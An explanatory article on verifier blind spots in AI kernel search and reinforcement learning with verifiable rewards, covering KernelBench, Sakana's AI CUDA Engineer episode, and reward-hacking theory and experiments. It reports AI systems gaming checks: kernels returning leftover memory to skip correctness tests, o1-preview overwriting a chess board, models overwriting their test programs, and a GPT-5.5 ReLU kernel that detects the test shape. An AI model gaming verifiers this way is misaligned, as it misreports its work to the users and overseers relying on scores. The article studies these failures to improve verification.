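# Verifier blind spots: wrong GPU kernels and labels that automatic checks accept

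## How an automatic check, or verifier, steers an agent

A verifier is an automatic procedure, such as a test suite for a computer program, that accepts or rejects a candidate output and gives it a score. Verifiers matter more now that AI agents do much programming and research, because an agent can write a program, submit it, read the result and try again hundreds of times without anyone looking at the attempts. This works well when good answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with faster code, labels for data, mathematical constructions or models of scientific measurements. However, almost every check accepts some wrong outputs, and a search for high scores tends to find them.

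Much of the evidence concerns GPU kernels. A graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of small calculations at once, and a GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation on it in parallel, such as multiplying two matrices. Neural networks spend most of their running time in kernels, so faster ones save money and electricity, but few engineers can write them well. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *KernelBench* that the first FlashAttention kernel, now crucial for running the Transformer models behind most chatbots, appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer.

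### The loop

The loop starts when an agent, usually one or more language models with a prompt and some tools, proposes a candidate program. The verifier runs the candidate on test inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference, a trusted implementation of the same computation. If the outputs match, the verifier measures whatever the user wants to improve, typically running time, and turns the measurement into a score. A selection rule keeps the candidates with the best scores. The agent then receives these candidates, often with timings and error messages, and uses them to propose new ones.

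In a small example, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI used ShinkaEvolve, its open-source framework for evolving programs, to improve code that its own team had written for a logic solver. The objective was to minimise the solver's execution time. After 320 trials, which cost about $60, the program ran roughly ten times faster.

The simplest form of the loop is repeated sampling, in which a model makes many independent attempts and the verifier picks the best. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with the model DeepSeek-V3 on 100 tasks that each asked for a faster sequence of GPU operations. It produced a correct and faster program on 4% of the tasks with one attempt each and on 37% with 100 attempts each. More attempts did not help where the model's chance of success was close to zero. On 34 variants of convolution, an operation common in image recognition, DeepSeek-V3 never wrote a correct kernel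 in 100 tries. Feedback can help more than repetition alone. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, went from 36% to 72% on the same 100 tasks when it could use error messages and timing profiles to revise its program over ten turns.

Evolutionary search adds an archive of scored programs. The system puts some of the good ones into each new prompt, with an instruction to vary or combine them.

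Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model itself on the verifier's scores. *Kevin* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way to write GPU kernels, with rewards for correctness and speed. The share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82%, and their mean speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the standard implementation.

The damage from a verifier flaw depends on the method. Repeated sampling may return one wrong candidate that the verifier accepted. An evolutionary search also uses that candidate as a template for later ones. In RLVR, it changes the network's weights, so the same trick can appear on tasks where nobody has seen it before.

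### What counts as a match, and as faster

Computers store most real numbers only approximately, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Two correct kernels will therefore rarely agree exactly. The usual test asks that every number in the candidate's output satisfy

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. With both set to 0.01, a reference value of 2 allows a difference of 0.03, and a reference value of 100 allows 1.01. Near zero the absolute term takes over. If the reference value is 0.005, the allowed difference is just over 0.01, so a candidate that returns zero passes. If all the reference values are that small, a kernel that computes nothing and returns an array of zeros passes too.

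Speed is measured against a baseline, the implementation the candidate has to beat. The speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's, so a kernel that takes 1 millisecond where the baseline takes 2 has a speedup of 2×. The same code often serves as both reference and baseline, normally a few lines in PyTorch, the most common library for neural networks. A high speedup may reflect a good kernel or a slow baseline. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp describes reaching a 232× speedup with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a competition to split matrices into two factors. That figure alone is not evidence of an error. The competition's checker rebuilt the factors from each submission and tested them directly.

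The standard collection of such tasks is KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton published with 250 tasks on three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a loss function.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good programmer would merge into one kernel to avoid moving data back and forth.
- Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks.

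Each task consists of PyTorch code and a function that generates inputs. The model has to return a replacement that does the same thing faster.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, in its own page on *KernelBench*, sets out the original acceptance rule. The verifier generates five sets of random inputs, always with the same array shapes, and accepts a kernel if its outputs match the reference on all five, with atol and rtol both at 0.01. The lab called this threshold generous and chose it to leave room for lower numerical precision and alternative algorithms. It fixed the shapes because the aim was to produce specialised kernels cheaply, and it stopped at five sets to keep evaluation fast. For speed, the harness runs each program three times to warm up and then averages 100 timed runs. The headline measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and has a speedup above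 p:

fast_p = (1/N) · Σ 1[kernel i is correct and speedup i > p]

So fast_0 is simply the share of correct kernels, and fast_1 the share that are correct and beat the baseline.

To see whether five input sets were enough, Ouyang and colleagues also tested 100 generated kernels on 100 sets. Fifty kernels passed every set. Nineteen returned wrong values and failed on every set, and the rest crashed, did not compile or returned arrays of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some sets and failed others, which is decent evidence that more inputs of the same sort aren't needed. The test doesn't show whether other sorts of input would reveal more errors, since KernelBench fixes the shapes for each task.

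In early 2025 the best models beat the PyTorch baseline on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Since then PyTorch's KernelAgent, an open system of cooperating agents, has reached 100% correctness on the 250 tasks. The reliability of that figure depends on which wrong kernels the check accepts.

### A blind spot in miniature

ReLU, a function that neural networks use constantly, returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. If a verifier tests candidate programs only on positive numbers, such as 1, 2.5 and 7, a program that returns its input unchanged will match the reference on all three. It will also run slightly faster, because it skips the comparison with zero. However, given −3, it will return −3 instead of 0.

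The blind spot of a verifier is the set of wrong outputs that it accepts. Here it contains every program that handles positive numbers correctly but gets at least one negative number wrong, including one that returns 1,000 for all negative numbers. Testing a million positive numbers would barely shrink the blind spot, while testing a single negative number would expose the program that returns its input. KernelBench would catch this mistake because its typical inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, and about half of them are negative. But it tests kernels on fixed array shapes, so it may accept a kernel that is right for 256 by 256 arrays and wrong for every other size.

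An agent could have produced the faulty ReLU in at least three ways. It may have overlooked negative numbers, which is an honest bug that the test misses. It may have tried dozens of variants and kept the fastest one that passed, without working out why removing the comparison didn't make it fail. That solution is overfitted to the test. Or it may have read the test file, found that all the inputs were positive and removed the comparison for that reason, which is a deliberate exploit.

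The program is the same line of code in all three cases, so it gives the same outputs in the same time and gets the same score. A hidden test, meaning a check on inputs that the agent has not seen and gets no feedback on, would show that the program is wrong, but not how the agent came to write it. That requires other evidence, such as the agent's notes or the order of its edits.

In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, msuiche describes a submission that briefly led a kernel competition with a time of 1.203 milliseconds because it reused a result from before the timer started. The fastest version that carried nothing over between runs took 29.932 milliseconds. The submission passed every numerical check because its output was correct, but its time was false.

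The usual name for these problems is reward hacking, which means gaining score by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the intended task. The name plainly fits an agent that reads the test file and acts on what it finds. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, his newsletter on AI research, describes such behaviour in experiments by Palisade Research, where OpenAI's o1-preview had the task of beating a strong chess program and sometimes overwrote the board. Whether the name also fits accidental bugs and overfitted solutions is open to dispute. It can be argued that it does, because the search as a whole exploited the flaw, whatever any model intended. But "hacking" suggests a purpose, and a forgotten minus sign is an accident. Someone deciding whether to install a kernel should reject it either way, but the distinction matters a good deal to someone judging the model, because a model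 that makes mistakes needs different remedies from one that looks for loopholes.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case began on 20 February 2025, when Sakana AI presented a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing GPU kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search in four stages. The system first rewrites a PyTorch module as a plain function, then translates the function into a working CUDA kernel. Third, it evolves the kernel for speed over ten generations of four candidates each, showing the models up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. Finally, it stores the results in an archive, from which it can draw examples for new tasks. Optimising one kernel cost about $15 and took under two hours.

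Sakana announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch for common operations. Its project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* gave speedups of up to 381× for instance normalization, a rescaling step in image networks, and 147× for multiplication by a lower triangular matrix. The median speedup Sakana reported was much lower, at 1.34× over all 250 KernelBench tasks and 1.52× over the 186 tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch. The company also released about 30,000 of the kernels and described more than 17,000 as verified, meaning they had passed its own checks.

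The release allowed outsiders to run the kernels. The Twitter user @main_horse did so and found that some had bypassed the correctness check. The announced speedups turned out to be wrong. Before publication, Sakana had already thrown out early results in which kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. This can happen easily because PyTorch recycles GPU memory. A kernel that requests an output array and writes nothing into it may get back memory that still holds the reference's correct answer.

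Within days, Sakana said in a statement reproduced by Halfacree that a weakness in how its test code handled memory had let some kernels skip the correctness check. The company added that the system could find further exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised, and promised a revision. In the amended paper on Sakana's site, Lange, Prasad and colleagues credit @main_horse and refer to "a small percentage of cases". Their chart shows a best speedup of about 4× for instance normalization, and their best kernel for the triangular matrix reaches about 4.5×. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, expected gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Techmeme in *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

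Sakana described its system as "cheating", and Clark called the episode reward hacking. Neither account establishes that any model intended to cheat, and the search could have produced these kernels without such intent. Of the 30,615 kernels in the archive, 13,134 had failed the checks, so the models often produced faulty programs. If a few faulty programs happened to disable the check or return leftover data, they would have looked both correct and extremely fast, and the search would have selected them.

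Six days before Sakana's paper, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). It reported filtering out KernelBench tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding errors probably dominate in that range. Lange, Prasad and colleagues knew of this work but kept the full set of tasks to allow a simple comparison with the original results.

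In September 2025 a largely overlapping team published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a revised system with newer models on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2. Its average speedup was 3.13×, well above the Kevin model's. After they removed the tasks they considered contaminated, the average was 1.49×, a 49% gain, which is within the range Ha had given.

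They removed tasks with outputs between −0.01 and 0.01, as METR had. They also removed tasks whose outputs barely changed with the random seed or the input, or were nearly uniform along one axis of the array, since a kernel can pass some of these while ignoring its input. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to pick out tasks whose reference code does needless work. The resulting list covers 19 tasks in Level 1 and about 70 in Level 2. It includes all four Level 2 kernels that the amended February paper had highlighted.

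One of those four tasks applies a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over its channels, and then applies softmax, which rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1. Averaging leaves one number in each set, and softmax turns any single number into 1, so the correct output is the same constant for every input. In the September run, a kernel that wrote the constant directly achieved 124×. That kernel alone adds 0.6 to a plain average over 200 tasks.

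Lange, Sun and colleagues call this kernel a cheat, although its output is correct. The same is true of their other example, which multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one. The PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix, nearly all zeros, and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication. If the diagonal matrix has size N and the second matrix has M columns, this takes N²·M multiplications. The kernel instead scales each row by one number, which takes N·M multiplications and runs 51 times faster. Ouyang and colleagues had found the same shortcut in their own experiments, with a 13× speedup, and presented it as an interesting algorithmic optimisation. Sakana's February paper advertised it with a 57× speedup, before Lange, Sun and colleagues described it as exploitation in September.

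All of these descriptions are defensible because they address different questions. The shortcut is mathematically valid and would be useful to anyone with that PyTorch code. But it is nearly worthless as a measure of skill in writing GPU kernels, since a competent programmer would get most of the gain by changing one line of PyTorch.

The fall from 3.13× to 1.49× shows that more than half of the headline figure depended on tasks that were poor tests of the skill in question. It does not measure how many kernels were wrong, because most of the Level 2 tasks on the list are there only because Claude judged the reference wasteful, and a correct kernel can still show an inflated speedup on such a task. The two averages also cover different sets of tasks.

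The 1.49× figure is itself uncertain because KernelBench tests and times each kernel on only one configuration of inputs. Lange, Sun and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs, and added language models that screen out faulty kernels before the GPU test. They used the benchmark to tune kernels for one array shape and then timed them on others. Kernels for layer normalization and for a small linear layer lost some of their advantage on the new shapes, while kernels for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept theirs.

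## Why a score guarantees no more than the verifier tests

Sakana's search kept the kernels that passed its check and ran fastest. Some had passed without doing the computation, which the search could not detect because the check was its only source of information about correctness. A slogan for this problem is that an optimiser cannot be more honest than its verifier. More precisely, a score guarantees no more than the verifier tests. With a little probability, we can use this claim to estimate how often the winner of a search will be wrong.

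### The exact claim

Let V(y) be the score that a verifier gives to a candidate output y, and let an optimiser be any procedure that uses only these scores to decide which candidates to keep, copy or reinforce. The optimiser treats candidates with the same score alike, so it does not favour a correct candidate over a wrong one that gets the same score because it lies in the verifier's blind spot. If the score also rewards speed, as it does for kernels, the wrong candidate wins whenever it is faster. The ReLU that returns its input unchanged beats the correct one because it skips a comparison.

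In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a version of this claim for models in training. They imagine a monitor with access to everything the training run produces, including the prompts, the model's responses, the verifier's verdicts, and the network's weights and gradients. They then compare a case where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both cases, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any monitor that relies on this record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

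The same argument limits attempts at repair. Suppose a procedure uses the record to make some accepted responses rarer. This helps if those responses are wrong, but the record would be the same if the right and wrong responses were swapped, and then the same step would do harm. No procedure can guarantee a good result in both cases from the record alone.

This is a worst-case result because it allows for every possible way of dividing the accepted responses into right and wrong. A programmer who finds no multiplication in a convolution kernel can rule out most of those divisions, using knowledge of convolution that did not come from the verifier.

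Running the same check again adds little, for a similar reason. Extra checks help to the extent that they fail on different outputs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models' mistakes overlapped less, and nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

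### How many accepted outputs are right

Three numbers determine how far to trust an accepted output:

- p, the share of candidates that are correct;
- t, the true-accept rate, or the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate;
- f, the false-accept rate, or the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability pt. It is wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)f. Dividing the first quantity by the sum of the two gives the share of accepted candidates that are correct:

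P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1−p)f)

A verifier with t = 0.98 and f = 0.02 accepts 98% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 294 of those and 14 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 95% of the candidates it accepts are correct.

Suppose the same verifier checks a harder task, where p = 0.02 and only 20 of 1,000 candidates are right. On average, it accepts 19.6 of the right candidates and 19.6 of the 980 wrong ones. An accepted candidate is now as likely to be wrong as right, although the verifier has not changed. The same effect occurs in screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even with an accurate test. If p is zero, everything the verifier accepts is wrong. DeepSeek-V3's p was close to zero on the KernelBench convolution tasks.

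More attempts don't improve the ratio. Suppose the system draws N candidates and returns one of the accepted ones at random. Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a correct candidate is

(pt / s) · (1 − (1−s)^N), where s = pt + (1−p)f

Here s is the probability that the verifier accepts a given candidate. The second factor is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N candidates, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the formula above, which doesn't depend on N, so the product can't exceed it however much computing power the user uses.

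### Why the fastest candidate is a special case

Kernel searches do not pick an accepted candidate at random. They pick the fastest. Suppose that every accepted wrong kernel outruns every right one, because it skips work that the right ones have to do. Then a single accepted wrong kernel is enough to spoil the search. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.02, each candidate has a probability of 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 of being both wrong and accepted. The probability that 100 independent candidates include at least one of these is

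1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 0.76

So the winner is wrong about 76% of the time, although 95% of the accepted kernels are right. The table shows how the risk grows with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Chance of returning a wrong kernel: random accepted candidate | Chance of returning a wrong kernel: fastest accepted candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 13% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 51% |
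| 100 | 4.5% | 76% |

To bring the 76% down to 5%, the builder would have to cut the false-accept rate from 2% to about 0.07%, which means accepting roughly one in 1,400 wrong kernels. An ordinary sample of test cases can't establish a rate that low, which is one reason to fuzz a verifier with large numbers of generated wrong answers.

The 76% figure depends heavily on how fast wrong kernels are assumed to be. A kernel that returns leftover memory takes almost no time, so it probably is faster than every correct one, but a kernel that mishandles the last row of an array takes about as long as a correct one. If wrong kernels were on the whole no faster than right ones, the fastest accepted kernel would be wrong only 4.5% of the time, the same as one picked at random. In an intermediate case, where one in ten of the accepted wrong kernels beats all the right ones, the chance of finding such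 a kernel is 13% with 100 candidates and 75% with 1,000. A short search can therefore miss a rare, very fast kind of error that would probably produce the winning kernel in a long one.

Iyengar proves that as the number of candidates grows, the top-scoring candidate's chance of being right approaches the share of right answers among candidates with the very highest scores, whatever that share is among lower-scoring ones. Picking the top score can therefore help when the score tracks correctness. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from several judges and reward models was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the combined score was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge's verdict. Running time is a worse guide than either, because leaving out part of a computation is an easy way to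 reduce it.

The calculation also treats candidates as independent draws with the same error rates, but real errors cluster by task. A verifier that accepts every wrong kernel on one task in fifty, and none on the rest, still has an average false-accept rate of 2%. The fastest of 100 candidates is then almost certain to be wrong on those tasks, but it is never wrong on the others. Correct answers cluster too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Iyengar measured 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

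Evolutionary search departs from independence in another way, because candidates derived from an accepted wrong kernel are likely to share its flaw. So the 76% is an illustration, not a forecast for a particular system. It shows that a search can return a wrong answer most of the time even when the average error rate is low.

### Goodhart's law and its successors

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually traced to his 1975 work, so the worry predates AI agents. It is a rule of thumb that does not specify when the measure starts to become less reliable or how bad the problem gets.

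Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the rule of thumb with a definition. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the system optimises. The pair is hackable if there are two behaviours, a and b, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

proxy(a) > proxy(b), but true(a) < true(b)

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, a worse result never scores higher than a better one. An incomplete measure can thus be safe if the things it leaves out are not worth more together than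 any one thing it includes.

Such safe cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, other unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition missing from the finite-case theorem, which excludes a degenerate case. It also derived the first theorem from a more general one that covers agents with faulty models of their environment.

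To apply the definition to kernels, let the proxy be the measured speedup of an accepted kernel, and let the true value be the same speedup if the kernel is correct and zero if it is wrong. The pair is hackable if the verifier accepts even one wrong kernel that is faster than a correct one. Almost any practical kernel verifier is hackable by this standard, which is strict because it counts any reversal, even one that a search may never find. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation.

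*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to what a user cares about. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference policy does. For someone who already has working PyTorch code, the question is then whether the search would leave them worse off than keeping that code.

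Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) studied the effect of the amount of optimisation on learned reward models, which are networks that predict how good an output is. Moya and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the loss in intended reward grows as optimisation against the proxy gets stronger. The curves from the experiments don't transfer directly to unit tests or kernel checks, because a learned reward model gives graded scores with errors spread over many outputs, while a test suite passes or fails each output.

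The main early result for pass-or-fail tests comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write short Python programs to solve tasks from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the original tests as the verifier. They then ran much larger hidden test suites on the programs that passed. One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

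Stroebl and colleagues pointed out that resampling cannot remove such errors, so a weak model with unlimited attempts may do worse than a strong model with one. They also found that when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong.

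They found that, among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Yet Iyengar, reanalysing their HumanEval programs for 17 models, found that the false-accept rate rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These results are compatible because the first is a share of accepted programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. Suppose the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. The formula then gives 88% correct among the weaker model's accepted programs and 97% among the stronger model's. The stronger model does better because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. So a builder who measures f with one model should measure it again after switching to a better one.

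### What changes when the model learns from the score

Search leaves the model as it was. RLVR changes the model, often through a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The method samples several answers to one question and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which three are right, one is wrong but accepted, and four fail. Accepted answers earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. All four accepted answers get an advantage of +1, including the wrong one.

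Whether the wrong answer then spreads depends largely on whether the verifier's errors follow a pattern. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the case where they don't. The verifier accepts any right answer with probability t and any wrong answer with probability f, regardless of what the answer looks like. Right answers then earn t on average and wrong answers earn f. If b is the model's share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the share changes over time as

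db/dt = −η · (t − f)/σ · b²(1−b)²

If t − f is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments with a small Qwen model writing Python, accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts.

For the verifier in the worked example, t − f is 0.96, so random errors of this kind would barely slow the training. Training averages over many verdicts, and scattered mistakes mostly cancel out. The same error rates spoiled the search for the fastest of 100 kernels because that search keeps a single extreme result.

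Systematic errors in a verifier do not cancel out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted specific flaws in an otherwise perfect verifier. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its progress stalled. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation Python code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

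Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model produced the rewarded behaviour at the start and whether that behaviour accompanied right answers. When it accompanies wrong answers, a common behaviour leads to collapse, while a rare one tends to fade because the genuine part of the reward discourages it.

Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that, like a kernel check with a tolerance, accepted answers within a fixed relative error of the true value. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a perfect verifier. They then accepted errors on only one side of the true value, which halved the accepted range. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the final results were worse, probably because the model learned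 to give answers that were consistently too high or too low. The thresholds, 10% and 100%, were far looser than a sensible kernel tolerance, but the experiment is good evidence that an error rate measured before training does not predict how much a flawed verifier will harm training.

False rejects did less harm than false accepts, because a model can learn to avoid them while still doing the task, whereas a false accept rewards it for not doing the task. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

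Moya and colleagues tested a more extreme case. A small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but began with wrong ones. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The researchers had taught the model some accepted wrong answers beforehand, so the experiment shows that a verifier can accept nearly all of a model's answers when very few are correct, but not how often this happens.

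### Training on a leaky test suite

Builders mostly face accidental flaws, not the planted ones that are convenient to study. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how accidental flaws affect training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the threshold for the main result before collecting the data. Two groups of five 400-step training runs used the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, 250 MBPP tasks and random seeds. They differed only in the tests that decided the reward. One group used MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other replaced them with a repaired suite of about 105 generated tests per task.

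Training with the leaky tests made almost no difference to the final model. Zhang scored both groups with the stricter tests on 292 unseen tasks, and the group trained with the repaired tests led by 0.20 percentage points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the limit for a harmless gap. During training, however, the leaky group collected 8.37 points more reward, so anyone following the training score would have overestimated its model.

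The extra reward came from predictable tasks. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and found 77 tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded answers later failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the stricter tests and confirmed 1,342 of them (48%) as genuine errors. The rest failed for other reasons, including errors in the stricter tests themselves, which sometimes rejected correct code. The confirmed share was 69% under the first version of the written rules for this review and fell as Zhang refined them.

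The model apparently did not learn to exploit these leaks, although they were systematic (the same wrong program passed every time) and the arithmetic experiments suggested that it might. The share of rewarded answers that failed the stricter tests showed no upward trend over 400 steps. Zhang repeated the design with two other small models and extended it to 800 steps, and again found no increase, although for one of the models the longer test would probably have missed a rise of about four points. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs, so the model was not repeating one exploit. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the models were already making and did not lead them to make new ones.

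A plausible explanation is that the leaks had little in common. To exploit missing test cases, a model would have to know which case is missing for each task, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum. If so, kernel benchmarks are more vulnerable than MBPP, because a single trick that exploits how the test harness handles memory can earn reward on every task. No experiment here tests that directly, and Zhang's result covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems.

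### Where the evidence conflicts

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors published up to September 2026 in *Checking the Checkers*. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Much of the apparent disagreement in the field comes from using "noise" to mean different things. One group of researchers flipped up to 15% of rewards at random, got results within two points of the best clean result, and concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Another group found noisy data destructive, but its noise consisted of wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

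Random noise isn't always harmless either. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In that case t is 0.7 and f is 0.3, so t − f is 0.4, and the equation of Rad and colleagues predicts slow learning but no collapse. Their theory describes an idealised process, whereas real runs have a limited number of steps and often a penalty for moving far from the original model. Both can turn a delay into a permanent loss.

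Researchers also disagree about which errors builders should reduce first. Some recommend avoiding false accepts even if that means more false rejects, while others recommend maximising t − f, which gives both equal weight. Rad and colleagues' own experiments support giving false accepts somewhat more weight. With t − f fixed at 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier. The case for this extra weight is stronger in kernel searches, because a false reject removes one candidate while a false accept can lead the search to return a wrong kernel.

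Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. Researchers still dispute the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Because a model can improve under a bad verifier, improvement is weak evidence that the verifier is sound. Gupta and Joshi also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, which limits how far any of these findings generalise.

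### What the slogan gets wrong

Models do not always exploit flaws in their verifiers. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, models could overwrite the program that tested them, but only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all even after training on examples that included some hacking, while two Qwen models started hacking within 100 steps. The starting point also mattered in simulations by Moya and colleagues, where correctness rose along with the reward when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the outset, but fell from the beginning when half were wrong.

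A model may therefore do the intended work for reasons unrelated to the score. It may have learned mostly from code that doesn't game its tests, or follow an instruction not to touch the tests, or lack the skill to find the verifier's flaw. Any of these can make its outputs more reliable than the verifier requires, but evidence of that reliability has to come from something other than the score, such as hidden tests or a reading of the code.

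## Checking that a GPU kernel computes the right answer

A hidden test helps only if it can catch errors that the visible test misses. The builder of a kernel verifier must choose which numbers to feed in, which array shapes to try, how much numerical difference to allow, how to handle special values such as infinity, and how many times to run the kernel. Each choice lets different errors through, and improving one usually does little to catch the errors that the others miss.

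### Input values

The ReLU that returns its input unchanged has turned up in practice. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Stanford, tested seven models on the KernelBench tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, three Claude models from Anthropic, two Gemini models from Google and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per task without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted.

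GPT-5.5's kernel for the ReLU task first checks whether the input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the shape used in the test. If so, it returns the input unchanged; otherwise it runs a proper ReLU. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374×, because the test inputs in the version of KernelBench that Zhang and colleagues used are random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The original KernelBench tasks typically drew their inputs from a bell curve, which includes negative numbers.

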